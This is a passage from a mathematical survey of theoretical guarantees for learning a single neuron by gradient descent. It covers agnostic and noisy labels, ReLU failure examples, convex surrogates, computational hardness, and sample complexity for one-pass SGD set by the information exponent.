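$$F(w_t)\le\mathrm{OPT}+O\Big(\sqrt{\frac{\log d}{n}}\Big),$$

where the constant depends on $L$, $\gamma$, $B_X$, $s$ and the confidence level. The logarithm comes from a concentration inequality for random vectors with sub-Gaussian norm, and it disappears if the noise is bounded.

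The improvement comes from the terms that contain the errors $r_i$, which now equal $-\xi_i$. The agnostic proof uses Young's inequality to bound these terms using the square of every error, as if all the errors pushed the weights away from $v$. An adversary can arrange something close to this. If $\|v\|<1$, then $v$ is a stationary point of $F$, so the product of its error and $\sigma'(v^\top x)\,x$ has mean zero. But the gradient at another point $w$ contains the same error multiplied by $\sigma'(w^\top x)\,x$, and this product need not have mean zero. If the noise has mean zero given $x$, its product with any function of $x$ also has mean zero, so it contributes nothing to the population gradient at any $w$.

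Let $K$ be an upper bound on the length of the average noise vector $\frac1n\sum_i\xi_i\,\sigma'(w_t^\top x_i)\,x_i$ at the iterates. Because $\|w_t-v\|\le1$, the noise lowers the inner product by at most $K$, and

$$\langle\nabla\hat F(w_t),w_t-v\rangle\ge\frac2L\hat H(w_t)-K .$$

The agnostic bound subtracted a multiple of $\hat F(v)$, which tends to OPT as the sample grows, whereas the corresponding term here, $K$, shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$. With step size at most $1/(4L^2B_X^2)$, the same induction shows that the squared distance to $v$ falls by at least $\eta K$ per step until $\hat H(w_t)\le4LK$, which takes at most $1/(\eta K)$ steps. At that iterate, $\hat G$ is at most $4(L/\gamma)K$. Because the noise has zero mean, $F=G+\mathrm{OPT}$ holds exactly, so in the final bound $L/\gamma$ multiplies the sampling error but not OPT.

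The printed proof has a gap in its bound on $K$. Frei and colleagues bound the average noise vector as if the coefficients $\sigma'(w_t^\top x_i)$ were fixed. They are fixed at $w_0=0$, where they all equal $\sigma'(0)$, but $w_1$ depends on the labels, and therefore on the noise, so the later coefficients do too. The proof builds on one by Kakade, Kanade and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression*, which does not have this problem. The updates of their algorithm, GLMtron, have no factor $\sigma'$, so the noise vector is $\frac1n\sum_i\xi_ix_i$ at every step.

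The induction keeps the iterates within distance 1 of $v$, so a uniform bound on the noise vector over that ball is enough. If $\sigma'$ changes gradually, the chain rule of Foster and colleagues gives a dimension-free bound of order $1/\sqrt n$. For the logistic neuron with labels 0 and 1, the largest noise vector over the ball has expected norm at most $1.01/\sqrt n$, compared with $0.18/\sqrt n$ for fixed coefficients. For a leaky ReLU, $\sigma'$ jumps at zero but takes only two values, so the $n$ coefficients form at most about $(en/d)^d$ patterns as $w$ varies. Applying the fixed-coefficient bound to each pattern gives $K$ of order $\sqrt{d\log(n/d)/n}$, which grows with the dimension.

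So the noisy-teacher proof also needs a uniform bound on part of the gradient, and for smooth activations it has less of an advantage over the landscape approach than the agnostic proof does. With a million examples, $K$ is about 0.001 for the logistic neuron and the bound on the excess risk is about 0.010, before any allowance for confidence. With 10,000 examples the bound is 0.096, which is worse than the 0.027 guaranteed by setting the weights to zero. For the same problem, gradient domination gave bounds of 0.0016 with a million examples and 0.016 with 10,000, at any point of the ball where the training gradient vanishes. That argument did not show whether gradient descent stays in the ball without a penalty on the weights. The induction shows that it does, up to the first good iterate.

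### Choosing the iterate

Both theorems guarantee only that some iterate before time $T$ has low risk. The learner cannot identify this iterate from its definition, because $\hat H$ depends on the unknown $v$.

One candidate is the last iterate, which the step inequality covers if the run is not too long. At a good iterate, the squared distance to $v$ may still grow, but by at most $\eta\,(5L/2\gamma)\hat F(v)$ per step. Over $\gamma/(\eta L\hat F(v))$ steps this adds at most 2.5, so every iterate stays within $\sqrt{3.5}\approx1.87$ of $v$, provided that $\gamma$ is the smallest slope on the wider interval. If the activation is smooth and the steps are small, the training loss never rises, so the last iterate's training loss is at most that of the earlier good iterate. Uniform convergence on the ball of radius 1.87 then bounds its population risk. For the logistic neuron, the wider ball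 raises $L/\gamma$ from 2.4 to 4.9. The learner does not know $\hat F(v)$, so it cannot compute when to stop. A run of order $\sqrt n$ steps is long enough for every OPT, but if OPT is not small, the later iterates may leave the ball that the proof covers.

Held-out data solve this problem. The learner sets aside $m$ examples, trains on the rest, and keeps the iterate with the lowest loss on the held-out examples. Kakade and colleagues recommend the same procedure for GLMtron. Since the iterates do not depend on the held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality applies to each of them, and a union bound covers all $T$. This is again uniform convergence, but over a set of only $T$ points. With 1,000 iterates, 10,000 held-out examples and losses between 0 and 0.5, every held-out loss is within 0.0115 of the corresponding population risk with 95% confidence. The chosen iterate therefore has a risk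 at most 0.023 above that of the best iterate, and no constant multiplies this error. The margin for a single iterate would be 0.0068, so covering all 1,000 adds only 0.0047.

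## What the single-neuron guarantees cost

The agnostic bound for the logistic neuron contains the factor $(L/\gamma)^3$, where $\gamma$ is the activation's smallest slope on the relevant interval. For a ReLU, $\gamma$ is zero, so the bound is infinite. Gradient descent on a ReLU can fail even on noiseless data, which explains part of the difficulty. The rest comes from the proof, and later work removed it.

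### A ReLU learns only from its active examples

The slope of a ReLU is 1 when $w^\top x$ is positive and 0 when it is negative. A gradient step is therefore a linear regression step on the *active* examples, those with positive $w^\top x$ (*How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, 2026).

An active example can have $w^\top x=0.01$ and $v^\top x=-1$. The two neurons then output 0.01 and 0, but their inner products differ by 1.01. If the label is 0, the example contributes about $0.01$ to $\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle$, which must be positive for a step to approach $v$. If the label is 0.02, the contribution is about $-0.01$, so a label error of 0.02 is enough to reverse its sign. For a leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 on the negative side, the outputs would be 0.01 and $-0.1$, and an error of 0.02 would be too small to do this.

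Frei and colleagues therefore bound the effect of all the label errors together, using the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For a ReLU and weights within distance 1 of $v$, this gives

$$\langle\nabla\hat F(w),w-v\rangle\ge2\hat H(w)-B_X\sqrt{2\hat F(v)} .$$

The subtracted term is now of order $\sqrt{\hat F(v)}$, whereas for strictly increasing activations it was a multiple of $\hat F(v)$. The same induction then shows that some iterate has $\hat H$ of order $\sqrt{\hat F(v)}$.

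Going from a bound on $H$ to a bound on the risk also requires an extra condition on the inputs, given below. On an input with $w^\top x<0<v^\top x$, the neuron outputs 0 where the best neuron outputs $v^\top x$. This adds to $G$ but not to $H$, so a small $H$ implies a small $G$ only under the extra condition. The resulting guarantee is a risk of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}+n^{-1/4}$. Getting the sampling term down to $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

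If the best neuron has a root-mean-square error of 0.02, OPT is 0.0002 and its square root is 0.014, 70 times larger. *Time/Accuracy Tradeoffs for Learning a ReLU with respect to Gaussian Marginals* (Goel, Karmalkar and Klivans, 2019) had already reached order $\mathrm{OPT}^{2/3}$ (0.0034 in this example) for Gaussian inputs by reducing the problem to learning a linear classifier. For a noisy teacher the label errors average out, and Frei and colleagues reach OPT itself for the ReLU too, under the same extra condition.

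### A realisable problem on which gradient descent fails

Single-neuron guarantees need some condition on the inputs. In *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) built noiseless data on which a ReLU neuron almost never learns from a random start. There are $d$ equally likely inputs, and the $i$-th is the $i$-th unit vector or its negative. The target $v$ satisfies $v^\top x_i=1/\sqrt d$ for every $i$, so it has norm 1 and is active on all the inputs.

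Each weight affects only one example. If $w^\top x_i$ starts negative, example $i$ is inactive and its weight has zero gradient, so the weight never changes and the example stays inactive. The starting weights are independent, and the sign of each input is chosen so that its example starts inactive with probability at least one half. By Hoeffding's inequality, at least a quarter of the examples are inactive with probability at least $1-e^{-d/8}$. For $d=100$, fewer than a quarter are inactive in at most about four runs in a million. The printed theorem has $e^{-d/4}$, which is a stronger bound than the inequality gives.

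Each inactive example adds $1/(2d^2)$ to the population risk, so the risk stays above $1/(8d)$ regardless of the amount of data, the number of steps or the step size. This bound is small in absolute terms, but it is a quarter of the risk at zero weights, which is $1/(2d)$.

Starting at exactly zero succeeds here, provided the software sets the ReLU's slope at zero to 1. Every example is then active at the first step, which makes all the inner products positive.

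Yehudai and Shamir rule out such data with a *spread condition*. The projection of the inputs onto every plane through the origin must have a density of at least $\beta$ at all points within distance $\alpha$ of the origin. Standard Gaussian inputs satisfy this with the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in every dimension. The inputs in the failure example project onto a few isolated points, so their projections have no density.

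Under this condition, for a unit vector $v$ and any $w$ of norm at most 2 at an angle of at most $\pi-\delta$ to $v$,

$$\langle\nabla G(w),w-v\rangle\ge\frac{\alpha^4\beta}{8\sqrt2}\,\sin^3\!\Big(\frac\delta4\Big)\,\|w-v\|^2 .$$

The proof drops every input on which either neuron is inactive. This can only lower the total, because no input contributes a negative amount. Both neurons are linear on the remaining inputs, so the proof reduces to an integral over a wedge in the plane containing $w$ and $v$. The wedge narrows as $w$ turns away from $v$ and vanishes when they point in opposite directions, which is where the sine comes from.

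Gradient descent with small steps then converges to $v$ geometrically from any start within distance 1 of $v$. A very small random Gaussian start is that close about half the time, roughly when its inner product with $v$ is positive. If the input distribution is the same in all directions, the angle between $w$ and $v$ never grows, and the success probability approaches 1 as $d$ grows. Yehudai and Shamir found in experiments that the angle can grow for Gaussian inputs with a nonzero mean.

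### Removing the square root

Frei and colleagues did not know whether $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ came from their analysis or from the nonconvexity of the risk. For Gaussian inputs it came from the analysis. This follows from the population risk, with standard Gaussian inputs and $\|v\|=1$. The label errors can lower $\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle$ by at most

$$\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(v^\top x)-y)^2\big]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\big[((w-v)^\top x)^2\big]}=\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{OPT}}\;\|w-v\| .$$

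Unlike the earlier bound, this one does not involve the length of the whole input, because only the input's component along $w-v$ matters. That length is about $\sqrt d$ for Gaussian inputs, so the 2020 bound grows as $\sqrt{d\cdot\mathrm{OPT}}$. The new bound also keeps the factor $\|w-v\|$, which the earlier proof replaced by 1.

For these inputs a direct calculation gives $\langle\nabla G(w),w-v\rangle\ge\tfrac14\|w-v\|^2$ throughout the ball of radius 1 around $v$. Hence

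$$\langle\nabla F(w),w-v\rangle\ge\tfrac14\|w-v\|^2-\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{OPT}}\;\|w-v\| ,$$

and small gradient steps approach $v$ until $\|w-v\|$ is at most $4\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{OPT}}$. There $G(w)$ is at most $16\,\mathrm{OPT}$, and the triangle inequality $\sqrt F\le\sqrt G+\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ bounds the risk by $25\,\mathrm{OPT}$. The argument is useful only if OPT is below $1/32$, since otherwise the final distance exceeds the radius of the ball.

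The same steps work for other inputs that satisfy the spread condition, but they give a weaker guarantee. For Gaussian inputs, the general inequality of Yehudai and Shamir gives a constant of about 0.0017 in place of ¼, which raises the factor from 25 to roughly 340,000.

*Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* (Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan, 2022) proves a bound of order OPT for a harder model, $\max(0,w^\top x+b)$, where the *bias* $b$ is also trained and the best neuron's bias is bounded. In the proof, the distance to $v$ shrinks, and $G$ stays below its value at zero weights by a fixed amount. The second property keeps the weights away from the origin, where the inequality fails. The proof covers full-batch gradient descent on a number of examples polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. A random start succeeds only with constant probability, so the learner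 runs gradient descent several times and compares the losses on fresh data.

In the same year, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that, for isotropic log-concave inputs, gradient descent on the squared loss plus a penalty reaches a risk of at most a universal constant times OPT, for both the ReLU and the logistic function. Inputs are *isotropic* if they have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, and *log-concave* if the logarithm of their density is concave, as it is for the Gaussian. Essentially all stationary points of the penalised risk are approximately optimal, so this is a landscape theorem for agnostic labels. The bad minimum of the two-example tanh neuron does not contradict it, because a distribution on two isolated inputs is far from log-concave.

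### GLMtron and the convex surrogate

GLMtron also handles inactive examples, because it leaves the factor $\sigma'(w^\top x)$ out of the update. In the failure example, an inactive input has output 0 and label $1/\sqrt d$, so GLMtron keeps increasing $w^\top x$ until the example becomes active.

GLMtron is gradient descent on the convex matching loss. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Approximation Schemes for ReLU Regression*, showed why this *convex surrogate* also tolerates agnostic labels. At its minimiser $w$ the gradient is zero, so $\mathbb E[\sigma(w^\top x)\,x]=\mathbb E[y\,x]$. Subtracting $\mathbb E[\sigma(v^\top x)\,x]$ from both sides gives

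$$\mathbb E\big[(\sigma(w^\top x)-\sigma(v^\top x))\,x\big]=\mathbb E\big[(y-\sigma(v^\top x))\,x\big].$$

For isotropic inputs, the right-hand side has norm at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{OPT}}$. If the surrogate is strongly convex, meaning its curvature is at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction, the left-hand side has norm at least $\mu\|w-v\|$, so the distance from $w$ to $v$ is at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{OPT}}/\mu$. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues proved strong convexity for the ReLU with log-concave inputs.

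For standard Gaussian inputs, $\mathbb E[\sigma(w^\top x)\,x]=w/2$, so $\mu=\tfrac12$ and the minimiser of the surrogate is $2\,\mathbb E[y\,x]$. Its risk is at most $9\,\mathrm{OPT}$ regardless of the starting point, compared with a bound of $25\,\mathrm{OPT}$ for gradient descent on the squared loss.

The surrogate's minimiser is usually not the best neuron, however large the sample. Let the labels be $\max(0,a^\top x)+\delta\,u^\top x$, where $a$ has norm ½, $u$ is a unit vector perpendicular to $a$, and $\delta$ is small. On the half of the inputs where the neuron is active, the labels are linear, and the best neuron is close to $a+\delta u$. The surrogate also counts the inactive half, so its minimiser is $a+2\delta u$. This minimiser has risk about $\delta^2/2$, twice the best neuron's $\delta^2/4$.

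A simple bound on how fast the surrogate's gradients converge would require roughly $d^4$ examples. Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues reduced this to order $d/\varepsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors, because their proof only needs a lower bound on the gradient's component along $w-v$.

Wang, Zarifis and colleagues (2023), in *Robustly Learning a Single Neuron via Sharpness*, weakened the assumptions further. Their condition of *sharpness* replaces strong convexity. It requires the component of the gradient along $w-v$ to be at least $\mu\|w-v\|$, and only at weights that are not already close to $v$. For the ReLU, sharpness follows from two properties of the inputs:

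- Among the inputs with $v^\top x\ge\gamma\|v\|$, for some constant $\gamma>0$, the second moment is at least a constant in every direction.
- In every direction, the probability of a value beyond $r$ falls faster than $r^{-4}$.

Only the direction of the best neuron needs a margin, so the result covers discrete data such as uniformly random vectors of $\pm1$, which the spread condition excludes. For tails of order $r^{-k}$, the learner needs about $d\,\varepsilon^{-2/(k-4)}$ examples, and for exponential tails only $d$ times a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. The algorithm is stochastic gradient descent on small batches. It needs only this many examples because the noise in its gradients shrinks as $w$ approaches $v$, down to a level set by OPT. *Learning a Single Neuron Robustly to Distributional Shifts and Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) extended constant-factor learning to problems where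 the input distribution also changes between training and use.

### Large biases defeat gradient descent

A negative bias enlarges the part of the input space where the neuron is inactive. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent*, had already found that training the bias makes learning significantly harder, even on realisable data, and creates new cases in which gradient descent fails.

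*Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how small errors in agnostic labels can give the correlation between input and label the wrong sign. A one-dimensional version of its example shows the problem. Let $x$ be a standard Gaussian, and let the best neuron be $\max(0,x-4)$, which is active on about three inputs in 100,000. A learner with zero weights has a loss of $1.5\times10^{-6}$ on these labels. Now give every negative input a label of 0.00025 instead of 0. This adds only about 1% to that loss, but the correlation $\mathbb E[xy]$ falls from $+3\times10^{-5}$ to $-7\times10^{-5}$. The loss depends on the square of the label error, while the correlation depends on the error itself, so tiny errors on many inputs can add little to the loss and still outweigh the signal in the correlation.

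In high dimension, a random initial weight vector is almost perpendicular to $v$. Among the inputs that activate the neuron at this initialisation, $v^\top x$ is close to a standard Gaussian, so errors of this kind can turn a gradient step away from $v$.

Guo and Vijayaraghavan proved that the failure is general. A *correlational* algorithm uses labels only through approximate averages of the form $\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]$, as many variants of gradient descent on the squared loss do. No efficient correlational algorithm reaches a constant times OPT for every bias. Their own algorithm does so in polynomial time by using the labels nonlinearly. It keeps the examples whose labels exceed $1/|b|$ in absolute value, takes the direction in which their inputs vary most as a first estimate of $v$, and improves this estimate with a reweighted form of gradient descent.

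### Unknown activations

All these methods require $\sigma$ to be known. For an unknown monotone activation with slope at most 1, *Agnostically Learning Single-Index Models using Omnipredictors* (2023) gave an efficient learner that needs only bounded second moments. Its risk is of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ and also grows with the norm of the weights. *Robustly Learning Single-Index Models via Alignment Sharpness* (2024) achieved a risk of a constant times OPT for activations whose slope on the positive side is at least some $a>0$. The constant is a power of $b/a$, where $b$ is the largest slope, so the guarantee does not cover activations with flat stretches on the positive side.

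For Gaussian inputs, the constant factor of the 2025 algorithm by Wang and colleagues does not depend on the slopes. Without estimating $\sigma$, the algorithm groups the inputs by the value of $w^\top x$ and, within each group, averages the label times the part of $x$ perpendicular to $w$. If the labels come from a neuron $v$ with any activation, every group average is a multiple of the part of $v$ perpendicular to $w$. The algorithm combines these averages into a matrix, whose leading eigenvector estimates the direction in which $w$ should move.

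The table compares these results for weights of bounded norm, leaving out constants and logarithms of $d$.

| Result | Neuron | Inputs | Examples | Risk, up to $+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | Gaussian | polynomial in $d,1/\varepsilon$ | order $\mathrm{OPT}^{2/3}$ |
| Frei and colleagues, 2020 | ReLU | bounded norm, spread condition | $1/\varepsilon^4$ | order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ |
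| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2020 | ReLU | isotropic log-concave | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | constant × OPT |
| Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU | isotropic log-concave | $d$ × power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | constant × OPT |
| the same | logistic | isotropic log-concave | $d/\varepsilon$ | constant × OPT |
| Awasthi and colleagues, 2022 | ReLU, bounded bias | Gaussian | polynomial in $d,1/\varepsilon$ | constant × OPT |
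| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | ReLU and others | margin along $v$, tails $r^{-k}$ with $k>4$ | $d\,\varepsilon^{-2/(k-4)}$ | constant × OPT |
| *Omnipredictors*, 2023 | unknown, monotone | bounded second moments | polynomial | order $\sqrt{\mathrm{OPT}}$ |
| *Alignment Sharpness*, 2024 | unknown, slope at least $a$ for positive inputs | Gaussian and similar | polynomial | power of $b/a$ × OPT |
| Guo and Vijayaraghavan, 2024 | ReLU, any bias | Gaussian | polynomial in $d,1/\varepsilon$ | constant × OPT |
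| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | unknown, monotone | Gaussian | $d^2$ × power of $1/\varepsilon$ | constant × OPT |

### Enough data, too little time

None of the efficient algorithms in the table reaches $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$, although the data are sufficient to do so. For the tanh neuron with weights and inputs of norm at most 1, uniform convergence guarantees with 90% confidence that, given a million examples, the exact minimiser of the empirical risk is within 0.012 of OPT, whatever the labels. An exhaustive search would come close to this minimiser, but a grid with a point within 0.01 of every weight vector can need up to $300^d$ points, or about $6\times10^{24}$ for ten weights.

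Strong evidence suggests that no method is much faster in general for the ReLU. Goel and colleagues reduced learning *sparse parities with noise*, which computer scientists widely believe to be hard, to agnostic learning of a ReLU with Gaussian inputs. In the parity problem, the inputs are random vectors in $\{\pm1\}^d$. The label is the product of $k$ unknown coordinates, flipped with some fixed probability, and the task is to find those coordinates. The best known algorithm takes about $d^{0.8k}$ steps, which is $10^{24}$ for $d=1000$ and $k=10$.

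The reduction multiplies each coordinate by the absolute value of a fresh Gaussian, which makes the inputs Gaussian and keeps their signs. For suitable $k$, a ReLU applied to the sum of the $k$ relevant coordinates then has correlation at least $2^{-O(k)}$ with the label. Suppose we delete one coordinate from every input. If it was relevant, the labels are independent of the remaining coordinates, and no ReLU can predict them. If it was irrelevant, the same ReLU is still correlated with the labels. A learner that reaches $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon=2^{-O(k)}$ can tell the two cases apart, so running it once for each of the $d$ coordinates finds the parity. If parities require time $d^{\Omega(k)}$, then learning a ReLU to within $\varepsilon$ of OPT requires time $d^{\Omega(\log(1/\varepsilon))}$.

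For gradient descent, the conclusion needs no unproved assumption. Gradient descent is a *statistical-query* algorithm, which uses the data only through averages of limited precision, and lower bounds for such algorithms have been proved unconditionally. Goel and colleagues conclude that gradient descent cannot always reach the best ReLU in polynomial time, even with Gaussian inputs. This result does not apply to the noisy teacher because its label errors have mean zero at every input, whereas parity labels have structure that no neuron captures.

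Later lower bounds raised the required running time to $d$ to a power that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. An algorithm by Diakonikolas, Goel and colleagues has a running time of this form. For sub-Gaussian inputs and any fixed $\eta>0$, it reaches $(1+\eta)\,\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ with a predictor that is not itself a neuron. The algorithm first finds weights $w$ near $v$, then predicts with a linear function where $w^\top x$ is clearly positive, zero where it is clearly negative, and a polynomial in between. The running time is polynomial in $d$, but the exponent grows as $1/\eta^3$, so $\eta=\tfrac12$ already gives an exponent of about 8.

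Without assumptions on the inputs, it is computationally hard even to get within a constant factor of the best neuron's loss. The 2022 hardness result of Diakonikolas and colleagues covers both ReLUs and sigmoids, and it applies even to learners whose output need not be a neuron. The evidence is a statistical-query lower bound and a standard assumption that systems of XOR equations are hard to refute.

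### The open questions of 2020

Frei and colleagues asked whether gradient descent on the empirical risk itself could match the surrogate's constant factor for the ReLU with log-concave inputs. The 2022 results show that it can, with a penalty added to the loss in the log-concave case. Frei and colleagues also asked whether some distributions make a better dependence on OPT impossible. The theorem of Guo and Vijayaraghavan gives such distributions, with Gaussian inputs, for correlational methods when the bias can be arbitrarily negative.

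Another question was whether any algorithm could reach $\mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon$ for activations other than the ReLU. Statistical-query lower bounds from 2021 make this unlikely for sigmoids with Gaussian inputs. Gaussian inputs have norm about $\sqrt d$, so these bounds do not settle the case the 2020 theorem covers, where inputs have a fixed maximum norm.

Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that no efficient constant-factor learner was known for ReLUs with arbitrary bias beyond Gaussian inputs, even when the activation is given. They consider linear classifiers with arbitrary bias, a special case of the monotone problem, a significant bottleneck.

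## One-pass stochastic gradient descent

The full-batch proofs for a single neuron need uniform convergence because the weights depend on the whole sample. One-pass stochastic gradient descent uses each example only once, so its analysis does not need uniform convergence.

Let $\ell_t(w)$ be the loss of weights $w$ on example $t$. The update is $w_{t+1}=w_t-\eta\nabla\ell_t(w_t)$. The weights $w_t$ depend only on earlier examples, so they are independent of example $t$, and

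$$\mathbb E[\ell_t(w_t)\mid\text{past}]=F(w_t),\qquad \mathbb E[\nabla\ell_t(w_t)\mid\text{past}]=\nabla F(w_t).$$

Each update is a gradient step on the population risk plus an error that has mean zero given the past. A running sum of such errors is a *martingale*, and its size satisfies inequalities much like those for sums of independent terms. The proof only has to bound the errors at the weights the algorithm reaches, one vector per step. The loss on example $t$ has to be measured before the update, because $w_{t+1}$ depends on that example.

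Using fresh data at each step also avoids the gap in the noisy-teacher proof of Frei and colleagues. In a one-pass run, $w_t$ does not depend on the noise $\xi_t$, so $\xi_t\,\sigma'(w_t^\top x_t)\,x_t$ has mean zero given the past.

### A noiseless neuron

For realisable labels, $y=\sigma(v^\top x)$, Frei and colleagues proved that one-pass stochastic gradient descent reaches a risk of $\varepsilon$ with order $1/\varepsilon$ examples. The activation and inputs satisfy the same conditions as in their agnostic theorem. Let

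$$H_t=\tfrac12\big(\sigma(w_t^\top x_t)-\sigma(v^\top x_t)\big)^2\sigma'(w_t^\top x_t)$$

be the one-example version of the auxiliary error $H(w_t)$. Because the label is exact, no example can push the weights away from $v$. With a step size of at most $1/(L^2B_X^2)$,

$$\|w_t-v\|^2-\|w_{t+1}-v\|^2\ge\frac{2\eta}{L}H_t .$$

The squared distance starts at 1 or less when $w_0=0$, so the sum of all the $H_t$ is at most $L/(2\eta)$, however long the run. For the logistic neuron with inputs of norm at most 1, the largest allowed step size is 16, and at that step size the sum is at most 0.0078.

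The proof then has to pass from $H_t$ to its conditional mean, $H(w_t)$. Since $H_t$ lies between 0 and $L^3B_X^2/2$, its variance is at most that maximum times $H(w_t)$, so the noise dies out as the error does. A martingale version of Bernstein's inequality uses this and gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_tH(w_t)\le4\sum_tH_t+2L^3B_X^2\ln(1/\delta).$$

For the logistic neuron at 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 0.125. Every iterate has norm at most 2, so the slope is at least 0.105, and dividing by 0.105 bounds the sum of the population risks by 1.19. After $n$ examples, the average risk of the iterates is at most $1.19/n$, or 0.00012 for 10,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality would give a rate of only $1/\sqrt n$.

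Picking one of the iterates at random gives this average risk in expectation. Frei and colleagues instead return the iterate with the smallest loss on its own example. This is a poor rule because a bad neuron can fit one example by chance. Their theorem guarantees only that a good iterate exists. The theorem also covers the ReLU under the spread condition, where Yehudai and Shamir had needed order $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, up to a logarithm.

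One-pass arguments also work for losses that are only nearly convex around a minimum. Chen, Liu and Tong (2021), in *Dimension Independent Generalization Error by Stochastic Gradient Descent*, bounded the excess risk for as long as the iterates stay in that nearly convex region. If the eigenvalues of the Hessian decay quickly, their bound depends on the number of weights only through logarithms.

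### The information exponent

These results assume that the algorithm starts within a fixed distance of the solution. In high dimension, a random start is nearly perpendicular to the hidden direction, and if the link function is not monotone, the gradient there can be almost uninformative. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, determined how many examples one-pass SGD needs to escape from such a start.

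In the single-index model, the response is $y=g(u^\top x)$ plus noise, where the inputs are standard Gaussian and $u$ is a unit vector. The learner knows the link $g$, minimises the squared loss over $w$, and rescales $w$ to length 1 after every step. The *overlap* $q=w^\top u$ measures progress. Weak recovery means that $q$ stays above a positive constant as $d$ grows, and strong recovery means that $q$ tends to 1. A random start has an overlap of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.03 for $d=1000$.

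The analysis expands the link in *Hermite polynomials*, $g=\sum_jc_jh_j$. The first few are $1$, $z$, $(z^2-1)/\sqrt2$ and $(z^3-3z)/\sqrt6$. They have mean square 1 and are mutually orthogonal when $z$ is a standard Gaussian. For two unit vectors with overlap $q$, the expectation of $h_i(w^\top x)\,h_j(u^\top x)$ is $q^j$ if $i=j$ and zero otherwise. The population risk is therefore

$$F(w)=\sum_{j\ge1}c_j^2\,(1-q^j)+\text{half the noise variance}.$$

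The *information exponent* $k$ is the smallest $j\ge1$ with $c_j\ne0$. The ReLU and the logistic function have $k=1$, the phase-retrieval links $z^2$ and $|z|$ have $k=2$, and $z^3-3z$ has $k=3$. Small changes to the link can change $k$ considerably, since removing the linear term from $z^3-3z$ leaves $z^3$, which has $k=1$.

The population landscape has no bad minimum on the half of the sphere where $q>0$, because $F$ falls as $q$ rises to 1. The difficulty is the flat region near $q=0$, where $F$ falls only as $c_k^2q^k$.

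### How long the search takes

Near $q=0$, one step changes the overlap on average by

$$\mathbb E[q_{t+1}-q_t\mid\text{past}]\approx\eta\,k\,c_k^2\,q_t^{k-1}-\tfrac12\eta^2Cd\,q_t .$$

The first term is the pull of the population gradient. The second comes from rescaling. The gradient on one example has squared length of about $Cd$ for some constant $C$, nearly all of it perpendicular to $u$, so a step lengthens $w$ and the rescaling then shrinks $q$. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, simplify the analysis by choosing the best step size at each $q$. This $\eta$ is proportional to $q^{k-2}/d$, and it gives

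$$\frac{dq}{dt}\approx\frac{A\,q^{2k-3}}{d},\qquad A=\frac{k^2c_k^4}{2C}.$$

Starting from $q_0=1/\sqrt d$, the time to reach a constant overlap depends on $k$:

- For $k=1$, $q^2$ grows by $2A/d$ per step, so the search takes order $d$ steps.
- For $k=2$, $q$ grows exponentially at rate $A/d$. It has to grow by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, which takes $d\ln d/(2A)$ steps.
- For $k\ge3$, the solution takes about $d\,q_0^{-(2k-4)}/((2k-4)A)$ steps, which is of order $d^{k-1}$.

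Each step uses one example, so the numbers of steps are also the sample sizes. For $d=1000$, ignoring constants, they are 1,000 for $k=1$, about 6,900 for $k=2$, a million for $k=3$ and a billion for $k=4$.

The calculation omits the martingale noise in the direction of $u$. For $k\ge3$ the initial step size is of order $d^{-k/2}$, so over $d^{k-1}$ steps the noise adds up to order $d^{-k/2}\sqrt{d^{k-1}}=1/\sqrt d$, the same size as the initial overlap. With much larger steps, the noise would exceed the initial overlap.

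Ben Arous and colleagues made this heuristic rigorous. The sample sizes they prove sufficient exceed those above by at most a factor of slightly more than $(\log d)^2$. With far fewer examples, and step sizes in the range their theorem covers, the overlap stays close to zero for the whole run. The sufficiency result assumes that the run starts with $q>0$. For even $k$, a negative start does no harm, because $-u$ gives the same risk as $u$. For odd $k\ge3$, a run that starts with $q<0$ drifts back towards $q=0$.

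Once the overlap reaches a constant, order $d$ further examples bring it close to 1 for any $k$. For $k\ge2$, nearly all the data is therefore used to reach that constant. In simulations by Ben Arous and colleagues with $d=3000$ and the link $z^3-3z$, runs from random starts used almost all of their 90 million examples to leave the region near $q=0$. Runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly with 1.5 million.

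The learner's activation also has to match the link. If their Hermite coefficients differ, the products of corresponding coefficients replace the $c_j^2$ in the risk, and some of these products can be negative. In one example the risk is $q^4-q^2$ plus a constant, and the overlap settles near 0.71, so SGD achieves weak but not strong recovery.

### Smoothing the loss

Correlational algorithms, which use labels only in averages, need order $d^{k/2}$ examples to run in reasonable time. This estimate relies on the heuristic that an average over $n$ examples has precision $1/\sqrt n$. Plain one-pass stochastic gradient descent needs far more examples when $k\ge3$.

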